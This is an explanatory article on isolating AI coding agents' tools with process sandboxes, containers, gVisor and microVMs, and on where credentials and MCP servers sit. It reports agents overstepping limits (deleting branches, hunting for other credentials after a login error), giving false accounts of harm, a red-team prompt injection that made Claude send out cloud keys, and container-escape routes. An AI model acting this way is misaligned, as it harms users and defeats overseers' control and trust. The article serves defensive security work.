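# Running AI agent tools in containers and virtual machines: isolation, network monitoring and control of logs

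## What does it mean to sandbox an agent's tools, and what harm does it limit?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until it has finished its task. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files, run commands and open network connections, often on a developer's own computer. Sandboxing an agent's tools means running them in an environment where the operating system or a virtual machine enforces limits on files, processes and network access, whatever the code inside tries to do. This limits the damage that a bad decision by the model can do, but does not improve the model's judgement.

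In the example used throughout, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the fix needs one new package from a public registry. The agent's workspace is the project directory. The developer's home directory, on the same machine, has a file the task doesn't need, `~/.aws/credentials`, which contains a key to the company's cloud account.

### From the model's output to a running process

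A language model produces text and cannot run anything. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that when a model "uses a tool", it only proposes a tool call, which is a request for one action. A separate program, the harness, carries out the request and returns the result. Anthropic makes the same distinction for its own product, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

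*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs a command, such as the one that runs the project's tests. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, including a shell tool that accepts a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model replies with structured data that names the tool and the command, in this case `pytest`. The harness runs the command in a new process on the local machine, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call, which can take hundreds of calls.

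The operating system decides what a process may do largely by the account it runs under. In the example, the developer started the harness and the harness started the tests, so the tests have the developer's rights, even though nobody granted those rights for this task. `pytest` and every process it starts can read the cloud key, overwrite the developer's shell settings and connect to any server on the internet. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes command-line agent tools in general as running with the user's permissions.

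Some harnesses restrict these rights by default. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six harnesses and found that Codex and Cursor sandboxed shell commands by default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot offered a sandbox as an option, and OpenCode had none. Codex and Cursor would still offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox.

The harness can inspect a command before starting it, but as NVIDIA points out, it cannot monitor or control the process afterwards. This matters because both ordinary steps in the example run code that the developer may never have read. A test suite executes whatever code the project contains, and a package can run scripts as it installs. In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the red team treats `pytest` and `npm install` as equivalent to running arbitrary code once an attacker can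 influence their inputs.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks by whether they begin with the user, the model or an outside attacker.

Users cause harm through malice, and perhaps more often through haste. They tell the agent to bypass a check that annoys them, or to run a destructive command they do not understand.

The model can cause harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes honest mistakes, where the agent takes a shared resource for a private one, from overeager behaviour, where it understands the goal but goes further than the user would have allowed. The company's incident log includes cases where agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and tried to change a production database. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching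 configuration files for other credentials it could use. In the running example, an agent could start a similar search after the package registry refuses a download, and the search would turn up the cloud key. Anthropic also lists the risk of a model pursuing a goal of its own, though it had not seen this in practice as of March 2026. According to Anthropic, better models do not remove the risk of harm, because they make fewer errors but are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid.

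Outside attackers can reach an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, a code repository or a tool's output so that the model follows them instead of doing what its user wants. They can also use older methods, such as planting harmful code in a package. The agent in our example is exposed to both, since it will read the new package's documentation and then install its code.

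Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The model took a wrong action in 130 of them and followed injected instructions in 21. Public reports are a poor guide to rates and probably understate attacks, because people notice a wiped directory at once but may never learn of a silent theft. Among the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project directory and 17% involved leaked secrets. Where the outcome was clear, 40% of the losses could not be recovered.

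All three sources of harm act through the same few operations, such as reading a file, writing one or opening a connection. Limiting these operations therefore works without anyone having to establish who or what was at fault; for example, a key kept outside the sandbox cannot leak from it.

### Why approval is not enough

The simplest safeguard is to ask the user before each action. Claude Code launched with that design, and Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved roughly 93% of the prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans and only 3% of its permission requests. The comparison is loose, since users may reject a plan over taste as well as safety, but it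 does suggest that people read requests that seem worth reading.

An experiment from the same article provides firmer evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in an environment built for the study and had less to lose than developers on real projects, who may be more vigilant. The decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading as prompts pile up. Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

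Anthropic sells the product that replaced those prompts, so independent findings are useful here. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which people rarely overstate.

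In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether users could decide in advance what an agent may do. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first wrote standing rules (allow, ask or never) for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The share of overreaching actions it blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on each action individually. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions until the agent acted, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

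Even a user who read every prompt carefully would miss some attacks, because a prompt shows a command's text but not its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, the standard command for compiling a Rust project. If one of the project's dependencies is malicious, its build script can read the user's private login key while the user sees a routine build request. Likewise, the request to install a package in the running example doesn't show what the installation will do.

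Software can also review tool calls. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks each call that the fixed rules have not already settled. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, so older descriptions of Claude Code as asking before every action are out of date for those users. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the people did.

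The classifier did less well on real cases. Anthropic ran the March 2026 version on 52 overeager actions from its employees' own sessions, and it let about 17% through, while blocking only 0.4% of ordinary actions. With so few cases, each one changes the miss rate by almost two percentage points. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the branch's history. More computing power may not fix this, because instructions often don't make clear what the user has agreed to.

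### What a boundary adds

With a sandbox, the user or an administrator decides beforehand which files and network destinations commands may reach, and the agent then runs freely within those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in internal use. This figure doesn't measure harm prevented, but fewer prompts can improve safety indirectly, because a person who sees a sixth as many is more likely to read them.

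An exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026 provides direct evidence for putting a boundary around an agent's tools. A researcher on an internal red team emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it, and the employee did. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but it included an instruction for Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

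Those runs repeat a single prompt, so they show that little stood in the way of this trick, but not how often such tricks succeed in general. Defences in the model rely on detecting a gap between what the user wants and what the agent is doing, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Approval prompts would have left the decision to the same user, whom the email had already deceived. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment could have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing network request whatever its purpose and keeping the credentials directory out of the agent's reach.

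Anthropic has since added a category of actions that it designed its classifier never to approve, such as sending secrets to outside parties. This narrows the gap, but the classifier must still recognise these actions. An operating system can refuse access to a file without making that judgement. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the limit applies to the running process and its children regardless of what the model chose to run. It also applies when an approved command does more than its name suggests.

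### Why files and network need limits together

If the sandbox in the example restricts files but leaves the network open, the agent can send out anything it can read, including the company's source code and any password left in the project. If the file limits cover only writing, the agent can also send out the cloud key.

If a sandbox restricts the network but leaves files open, an agent can alter the many files on a developer's machine that other programs trust and execute, such as the settings a shell loads at startup. This can cause code to run later outside the sandbox, where no network limit applies. The guide that preceded the current documentation, Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, warned of both failures and advised users to check that their settings for one kind of limit do not undo the other. NVIDIA's red team likewise lists network controls and a block on writing outside the workspace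 among its mandatory measures.

Default settings may supply only part of this. In June 2026, the sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands let them write only to the working directory and pre-approved no network destinations. Commands could still read almost the whole computer, however, and Anthropic named `~/.aws/credentials` among the readable files. In the example, the test run could therefore read the cloud key, and only the network limit would keep the key on the machine until the developer added its directory to the list of forbidden paths. This would surprise many users. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, and 82.2% said they grant permission more readily in an isolated environment. Users who grant more permission because of a sandbox need to know what it still allows.

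A sandbox cannot prevent all harm, and it can also interfere with legitimate work. The agent needs to be able to change the project, so it can also ruin it, and more than half of the harm that Zhong and colleagues classified fell inside the project directory. They also found 41 reports of sandboxes that were poorly suited to the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate builds and test runs, and repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox led users to switch it off altogether.

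The example therefore involves three jobs. The first is to confine the agent so that it can reach the workspace and the package registry, but not the cloud key or the rest of the internet. A process sandbox, a container or a virtual machine can do this.

A sandbox leaves some paths open on purpose, and data can leave through them, as an outside report about an Anthropic desktop product showed. Someone has to monitor what crosses the boundary while the agent works.

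The third job is recording, so that the developer can later reconstruct which commands ran and which files changed. The developer can't rely on the agent's own account. In the public reports that revealed how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. But a log detailed enough to correct the agent's account can also be dangerous, because if a command prints the cloud key, a complete log of its output will contain the key.

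## How do process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines separate an agent from its host?

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the disk, memory and network, and other programs use them by sending it requests called system calls. Suppose code in the new package from the running example makes a system call to open `~/.aws/credentials`. Without a sandbox, the kernel checks that the process runs under the developer's account and that this account may read the file. It then returns a handle, which the process uses to read the key.

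A sandbox changes either the rules for an agent's system calls or the program that handles them. Process sandboxes and containers add rules to the host's kernel. gVisor handles the calls in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program, and a virtual machine has its own complete kernel. In every design, the boundary holds only if certain code, called the trusted computing base, has no exploitable bugs. The designs differ mainly in how much of that code the agent's commands can reach.

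*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists 22 agent sandboxes. Twelve give the agent a separate kernel, seven share the host's kernel, and the other three offer both or rely on a language runtime. The sandboxes built into Claude Code and Codex share the host's kernel.

### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox restricts one command and everything that command starts. On Linux, both Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, a tool built on a kernel feature called namespaces. A namespace gives a process a private view of one kind of resource, such as the file tree, the list of processes or the network. Bubblewrap builds a file tree from directories the harness chooses and can make some of them read-only. If the tree leaves out `~/.aws`, the kernel returns an error when the process tries to open a file there, because the file does not exist in that process's view. If the tree includes the directory, as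 Claude Code's did by default in June 2026, the process can open the file.

Landlock, another part of the Linux kernel, attaches rules to a process and leaves the file tree unchanged. When the process tries to open a file, the kernel checks the path against the permitted directories and blocks access to anything outside them. A process can restrict itself without administrator rights. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) is a sandbox for agent commands built around Landlock, which it also uses to limit network ports and some communication between processes. It does not start on kernels older than Linux 6.12, rather than silently apply a weaker policy.

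A third Linux mechanism, seccomp, filters system calls by type before the kernel acts on them. It cannot reliably filter by file name, because an open call passes only the memory address of the name, and the process could change the name after the check. Harnesses therefore use seccomp to block whole types of call. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists bubblewrap plus seccomp as the Linux default for Codex. In Claude Code, the seccomp filter is optional and blocks Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine.

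A fixed seccomp filter cannot check some details of a system call, such as the address a process wants to connect to, but seccomp can pause the call and pass it to a supervisor outside the sandbox. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the process cannot swap the address after approval. This extra step raised the median round-trip time for a small message from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

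On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. The harness writes a profile of permitted operations and starts the command under it. The kernel then checks each open call against the profile.

Windows had no close equivalent. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why OpenAI's team rejected three existing features:

- AppContainer suits applications that know in advance what they will need, and a coding agent may run any tool on the machine.
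- Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have put the agent on a separate desktop, away from the user's real project. Home editions of Windows do not include it.
- Integrity levels would have opened the workspace to every low-trust process on the computer, including ones that have nothing to do with Codex.

Wiesen's team created a special identity for the sandbox and gave it write access only to the workspace and any extra folders the user lists. When a sandboxed command tries to write a file, Windows checks that both the account and at least one identity on a restricted list have write permission. The first prototype discouraged network access through environment variables, which a program could ignore. The later design runs commands under separate local accounts, and a firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from one of them. Setting this up requires administrator rights.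 The team meant the sandbox to read whatever the user can, so an attempt to open the cloud key would normally succeed.

In all of these sandboxes, the host's kernel still handles the agent's system calls. A bug in any call that the filter allows could give the agent's code control of the machine. Wang and Zheng say their tool does not defend against kernel vulnerabilities, and they recommend a microVM where hostile users share a computer. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs, but says that how Seatbelt compares with a microVM depends on the attacker.

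The sandbox can also fail to start. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, bubblewrap, the tool that sets up the sandbox, cannot create the namespaces it needs until an administrator adds a profile for it. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code cannot start its sandbox, it shows a warning and runs commands without one, unless the setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` is on. An organisation that depends on the sandbox should turn that setting on.

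### Containers

A container packages a program with its own file tree, called an image, and runs it on the host's kernel. Docker is the best-known container tool. Containers use the same namespaces as bubblewrap and usually a seccomp filter. They add control groups, which cap the memory, processor time and number of processes a container can use. Linux divides the authority of root, the administrator account, into separate powers called capabilities, and containers drop most of them.

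When code in a container tries to open `~/.aws/credentials`, the kernel looks for that path in the container's own file tree. The image doesn't contain that file, so the call fails. A container is a safer starting point than a process sandbox that exposes the host's whole file system and then hides parts of it, because code in the container can't access a host directory that the developer forgets to mention.

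Containers still share the host's kernel, which is part of the trusted computing base along with the container runtime, the program that sets up the namespaces and starts the process. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them.

*Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) reviews seven vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2024 that let code out of a container. Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) was an initialisation error in the kernel that let a process write to memory it should only have been able to read. CVE-2022-0492 was a flaw in the kernel's control groups. In CVE-2024-21626, runc, the runtime that Docker uses, left open a handle to the host's file system. Patching the kernel fixes the first two, and patching runc fixes the third. Rebuilding the container image fixes none of these three, because the kernel and runc belong to the host.

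An agent can also trigger a kernel bug by accident. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent searched every file on the system for a piece of text, and when the search reached a special kernel file, it triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Such a crash stops every container that shares the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, partly to keep another boundary between them and the physical computer.

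Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so Docker Desktop on a Mac runs them inside a Linux virtual machine. A bug in the virtual machine's kernel exposes the other containers and any folders the user shares with them, but it doesn't directly expose the macOS kernel.

### Settings that undo a container's isolation

Misconfiguration weakens many containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (March 2026), a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, found that the leading models of the time reliably escaped containers with common misconfigurations, and stronger models have appeared since.

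Docker's privileged mode restores the capabilities that Docker normally drops, removes the default filters and gives the container access to the host's devices. Root inside the container then has much the same power as root on the host. People usually turn on privileged mode to get a failing tool to work, though adding a single capability would often have been enough.

A mounted Docker socket is just as serious. Programs use the socket, normally `/var/run/docker.sock`, to send commands to the Docker daemon, the background service that creates containers. The daemon usually runs as root on the host, so any program that can write to the socket can use the daemon's root privileges. Anthropic warns that allowing access to the socket effectively grants access to the host. The danger is easy to overlook because the socket looks like any other shared file in a configuration file.

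A mount makes a host directory visible inside the container, so a broad mount can expose private files without any bug. If the developer in the running example mounts the whole home directory instead of the project, the cloud key is back in the container's file tree and the open call succeeds. If the mount is writable, the agent can also change the developer's shell settings.

A harness's own sandbox may not work inside a container, because the container forbids system calls the sandbox needs. Anthropic offers a weaker sandbox mode for this case and advises using it only where the outer container already provides enough isolation. OpenAI suggests turning off Codex's sandbox inside the container and relying on the container for isolation. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, and limits the advice to trusted repositories.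 The credentials a harness needs to run can therefore become the most valuable thing in the container, a problem the next section covers.

### gVisor

Google developed gVisor to put more code between a container and the host's kernel. gVisor's security introduction explains that filters such as seccomp limit the system calls a program can make, but the program still uses the same large kernel and is therefore "only one system call away from host compromise".

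gVisor intercepts the new package's open call and passes it to the Sentry, a program that reimplements Linux system calls in Go. gVisor's *Security Model* says that the Sentry never forwards the agent's call to the host. The Sentry looks for the path among the container's files and, if it needs a file from the host, requests it from the Gofer, a separate process that manages those files. The Gofer returns a handle, which the Sentry uses to read the file. The Gofer cannot supply a cloud key that nobody has mounted into the container.

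The Sentry runs with few rights and may make only a short list of host system calls. It cannot open files unless the directfs option is on, or create network sockets unless host networking is on. An attacker who finds a bug in the Sentry would therefore need a second bug, either in the Gofer or in the host calls the Sentry can still make. The Sentry is also written in Go, which reduces the memory errors behind many kernel exploits.

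The weakness of this design is compatibility, because the Sentry has to reproduce Linux's behaviour, including its oddities. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 coding test cases both in ordinary containers and under gVisor. The pass rate was 86.78% in ordinary containers. Under gVisor, it was 85.18% at first and 86.91% after the team traced and fixed the differences.

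Those totals are reassuring, but the failures were concentrated in a few projects, where one missing feature could break hundreds of cases. Even after the fixes, gVisor passed 97.75% of the 89 tasks in a terminal benchmark, against 100% for ordinary containers. One discrepancy made a common terminal program use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. Tencent's engineers published the results on gVisor's own site and had the staff to fix the problems they found. A smaller team with unusual software should run its own test suite under gVisor before depending on it.

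### Virtual machines and microVMs

A virtual machine gives the agent's tools their own kernel. A program on the host, called a virtual machine monitor, creates a simulated computer with a virtual disk and network card. The processor's virtualisation features let the virtual machine run most instructions at full speed while preventing it from accessing the host's memory.

The guest's kernel handles the open call. It finds no `~/.aws/credentials` in its own file system and returns an error. For a file that does exist, the guest's kernel may need to fetch data from the virtual disk. The monitor then reads that part of the disk from a file on the host. The agent's code never sends a path to the host's kernel, and a bug in the guest's kernel gives an attacker control of only the guest.

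A virtual machine's isolation depends on the virtualisation support in the host's kernel (KVM on Linux), the monitor, the virtual devices and the processor. This is far less code than a whole kernel exposes to a container. A microVM reduces the amount of code further by leaving out most of the virtual devices. Firecracker, the microVM monitor that Amazon built for its cloud services and described in a 2020 paper, has only a handful. Kata Containers runs each container in its own lightweight virtual machine and lets people keep their container images and management tools.

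Shared folders are an exception to this separation. Docker's *Architecture* explains that Docker Sandboxes, a microVM product for coding agents, can share the user's real workspace with the guest. When the agent edits a file there, the virtual machine monitor's file-sharing code makes the change on the host. That code is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and the virtual machine does not protect the shared files from the agent.

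Sources disagree on whether a virtual machine is safer than gVisor. Moore and Zenla argue that gVisor is less safe because it still relies on the host's kernel and file system, and *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) also ranks it below full virtualisation. gVisor's developers reply that a virtual machine depends on the host too. They argue that the code that simulates hardware can be more complicated than a simple system call, and that the virtual machine monitor often runs without a sandbox. Moore and Zenla partly agree, since KVM is part of the Linux kernel, and they cite attacks that exploit the way Kata and Firecracker pass work to it. Their own product avoids KVM, so they have an interest in making this point.

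The disagreement is about implementations. A microVM with few devices and no shared folders exposes very little to an attacker, while a general-purpose virtual machine with graphics, sound and file sharing exposes much more. Either protects against kernel bugs much better than a plain container does. Anthropic reports that seccomp, gVisor and hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines) have all been dependable across its products, but that a proxy it wrote itself failed. This is one company's experience, but it fits a common finding in security that new code breaks before code that others have attacked for years.

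### When the agent has to build containers

Many software projects use Docker to build or test their code, so an agent working on them needs to run `docker build`. This is awkward in all shared-kernel designs. Anthropic says the `docker` command does not work in Claude Code's sandbox and suggests running it outside, where it uses the host's daemon. A container with the host's Docker socket mounted also uses the host's daemon. The third option, running a Docker daemon inside the container, normally requires privileged mode.

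Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) gives this as the main reason for its product's design. Each sandbox is a microVM with a private Docker daemon, so the agent can be root, install packages and start containers without any authority over the host. Docker sells the product, but DeepSeek independently arrived at the same arrangement, running Docker inside Firecracker microVMs. DeepSeek had to add a separate virtual disk for Docker's data because Docker's storage system would not work on the layered file system that the guests otherwise use.

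Docker Sandboxes do not share images with one another, so ten sandboxes that need the same large image each store a copy. If the agent only has to run tests inside an existing container, a developer can avoid this duplication by building the image beforehand and starting the agent in it.

### What each design costs

Published start-up times for the same technology can differ by a factor of almost twenty. Firecracker's specification gives a boot time of 125 milliseconds and a memory overhead of less than 5 MB. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) repeats these figures but warns that they do not apply to other microVMs. Moore and Zenla measured 2.4 seconds for Firecracker. They timed everything up to a running container, whereas the specification covers only the virtual machine.

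Two sets of measurements are documented well enough to use. Wang and Zheng ran a one-word print command 20 times on a six-core AMD machine with 8 GB of memory. Moore and Zenla started a small container, whose image was already on disk, five times on an eight-core Intel server with 16 GB. Each column in the table comes from a different machine and task, so only figures within a column are comparable.

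| Design | Wang and Zheng, May 2026 | Moore and Zenla, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Sandlock) | about 6 ms | |
| Container (Docker) | about 44 times as long | 572 ms |
| gVisor | | 684 ms |
| Kata Containers | | 1,913 ms |
| Firecracker | | 2,422 ms |

This startup delay matters more when sandboxes start often. An agent that works for an hour in one microVM waits the two seconds only once, but a harness that creates a new sandbox for every command might wait hundreds of times. A process sandbox has a clear advantage in the second case.

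Operators can also avoid a fresh start by saving the memory of a running microVM as a snapshot and restoring it on demand, which *Aquifer* (2026) calls the main remedy for slow microVM starts. Loading packages and data also takes time, whatever the isolation boundary. *Readie* (2026) keeps them in the snapshots of container-level sandboxes, which shortened both start-up and total running time on 15,000 scripts.

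Memory limits how many sandboxes fit on one machine. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on a single server, which Huang and colleagues describe as loads that worked, not as limits. The four-to-one ratio is only a rough guide because the containers and microVMs ran different tasks. MicroVMs use more memory partly because the host and each guest may keep separate copies of the same file data, and a guest does not automatically return memory it has finished with. In DeepSeek's tests, sharing one copy of the file data among microVMs cut peak memory use by 40.2%. The memory overhead matters much less to a developer who runs one or two sandboxes on a laptop than to a company that runs thousands.

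How much a running sandbox slows a program depends on what the program does. Most designs run calculations at close to normal speed. In Moore and Zenla's processor test, Docker, gVisor and Kata performed within 1% of one another on the same host system. Firecracker ran at about half their speed, which Moore and Zenla attribute to the software that assigned its processors rather than to virtualisation itself.

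Programs that make many system calls slow down most under gVisor, because every call goes through the Sentry. In an old benchmark published by gVisor (2021), the simplest call took 62 nanoseconds on plain Linux, 830 with gVisor's KVM method and 6,249 with the slower ptrace method. gVisor has since adopted a faster method, Systrap, which its *Platform Guide* recommends inside virtual machines, while KVM is usually faster on a physical server. Many of the figures in circulation predate this change. Jim Junior (2026) asked in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* why the project's published numbers did not match new tests, and Zach Koopmans of gVisor answered that the Performance Guide was about six years old and predated Systrap.

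Recent measurements still show that gVisor and Kata slow programs down. In Moore and Zenla's tests, which ran gVisor with Systrap, a simple web server took 220 milliseconds to answer a batch of requests under gVisor, compared with 15 under Docker. Compiling the Linux kernel took at least 50% longer under both gVisor and Kata than under Docker. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor slowed sequential file reads by 20 to 40% in one healthcare deployment, but that this was unimportant because the agents spent most of their time waiting 0.5 to 3 seconds for each reply from the model. The slowdown would matter more for a coding agent that compiles a large project.

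Virtual machines handle most system calls inside the guest, and in Moore and Zenla's tests both Kata and Firecracker created new processes faster than Docker did. There is little evidence on how Docker's microVMs affect the time a whole build takes. *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload*, a post on Docker's own blog, reports a single comparison in which a website build took 1 minute 45 seconds on the host and 1 minute 29 seconds in the sandbox, and it attributes the difference to noise. The test also exposed a compatibility problem, as one component assumed a smaller unit of memory than the guest used and failed after the build had finished.

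The designs also differ in where they can run. Firecracker needs Linux and hardware virtualisation, which is unavailable on many rented cloud machines. According to Moore and Zenla, the cheapest physical server on Amazon's cloud costs more than $4 an hour, compared with less than a cent for the smallest virtual server. Tencent chose gVisor partly because it runs on ordinary cloud machines. For laptops, Docker wrote a new virtual machine monitor that uses the virtualisation features of macOS, Windows and Linux, because Firecracker supports only Linux.

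### Choosing between them

The choice between a process sandbox, a container and a virtual machine depends on who wrote the code that will run, who else uses the machine, and what an attacker would gain from a kernel bug.

A process sandbox is usually enough for a developer's own project with familiar dependencies, on a computer nobody else uses. It starts in milliseconds, works on the real files and stops the ordinary accidents that make up most public reports of agents misusing files. It has to be configured to hide credentials, because the defaults may not hide them. A container that mounts only the project directory gives similar protection against kernel bugs and hides everything outside the project from the start, so it is the better choice when the project already has a container image.

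Code from strangers needs a separate kernel, or at least gVisor, when the machine also holds something valuable. The same applies when an agent works for hours without supervision, because nobody has read the code it writes and runs. If the agent must run Docker, a microVM with its own Docker daemon is the cleanest solution. DeepSeek uses containers for most software tasks and microVMs for security work, where the agent's job may be to attack software.

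When different customers share a machine, a plain container should not be the only boundary between them, because one kernel bug would expose all of them, including those who never agreed to run the agent. gVisor suits operators who rent ordinary cloud machines and can test their software against it. A microVM suits those who have hardware virtualisation and want a full Linux kernel. Anthropic's products follow a similar pattern. Its chat service runs code in gVisor on its own servers, Claude Code uses a process sandbox for developers, and Claude Cowork, a desktop product for people who may not be able to judge a shell command, runs code in a virtual machine.

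The running example puts a stranger's package on the same laptop as the company's cloud key. A process sandbox that blocks `~/.aws` would stop a package that tries to read the key directly, but one that exploits the kernel could get around the block, and the company could lose its whole cloud account. If the key has to stay on that laptop, the install and the tests belong in a microVM that shares only the project directory. If the developer can move the key elsewhere or replace it with one that grants very little access, a kernel exploit would do far less damage and the process sandbox becomes a reasonable choice.

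## Which parts of an agent belong inside the sandbox, and where should its credentials stay?

A sandbox limits only the programs that run inside it, and an agent consists of several programs. The harness runs shell commands and has built-in tools for reading and editing files. It may also start MCP servers, which offer the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Even if a developer runs the tests in a well-built microVM, an MCP server running outside it can steal the developer's cloud key.

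Products draw the boundary in three different places:

| Inside the sandbox | Example | Outside the sandbox | Who can make an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Harness, file and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers | The harness, once a user, a rule or a classifier approves |
| Code the agent writes and runs | Claude Cowork after its redesign | Harness, local MCP servers | The user and administrator, who choose the shared folders and MCP servers |
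| The whole agent | Claude Code in a container or virtual machine | Whatever the owner leaves outside | Whoever configures the container or virtual machine |

### Only shell commands inside

Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start. As of October 2026, according to Anthropic, the file and web tools ran outside it, and the harness checked them against permission rules. Hooks, local MCP servers and helper commands ran with the user's full access.

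Suppose the developer in the running example blocks sandboxed commands from reading `~/.aws`. A shell command that tries to print the cloud key now fails, but the harness's Read tool can still open the file. The sandbox's list of forbidden paths doesn't apply to that tool, so the developer needs a second rule for it. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, the guide for an open-source framework, recommends both rules for this reason. The sandbox's list of allowed domains also doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages.

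There is a reasonable case for leaving the built-in tools outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* points out that they do not start arbitrary code, so the harness can identify each file before opening it. It cannot do this for MCP servers or hooks, which are separate programs. A badly written or malicious one can read anything the developer can.

The harness also decides whether to sandbox each command. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can ask to rerun it outside. The user decides whether to allow this in manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode. If the user has chosen to bypass permissions, the command normally runs outside without a prompt. A rule that allows a command also approves its rerun, so a developer who adds such a rule for `curl` to avoid prompts also allows it to run without a sandbox.

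Administrators can switch these reruns off with the setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands`. Commands on a separate exclusion list still run outside the sandbox. That list needs care because an excluded command may, like `docker compose`, take its instructions from a workspace file that the agent can edit.

Codex similarly has the user or a second agent review requests to leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI, the action doesn't run if the automatic review fails or times out. NVIDIA's red team recommends a new approval for every exception and says that a single approval covering later runs is inadequate. This advice works only if exceptions are rare enough to avoid approval fatigue.

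### The harness outside and the agent's code inside

The first version of Claude Cowork ran everything, including the harness, in a virtual machine. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, where an injected instruction or a tired user's click can lead the harness to run a command outside the sandbox. In the original Cowork, no program outside the virtual machine could exempt a command from isolation.

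Anthropic found this design unreliable. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude could not help the user find the fault. The company therefore moved the harness to the host but kept code execution in the virtual machine. It describes the effect on security as minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network destinations the code can reach.

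That is a fair description of the risk from code the agent runs, but it doesn't cover the harness. The harness processes text from the model and from files that a stranger may have written, and it now does so on the user's own computer. A bug in the harness could therefore expose the host, when previously it would have exposed only the guest.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were harder to audit inside it, and updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on. Some could not work inside it at all because they had to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases. The drawback of moving them is that each local server now runs like any other program the user installs, and the administrator has to decide which ones to trust.

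Remote MCP servers were unaffected because they never ran on the user's computer. But the operator of a remote server can change what it does after the user has approved it. With a local server, the user can at least read the code and stay on one version.

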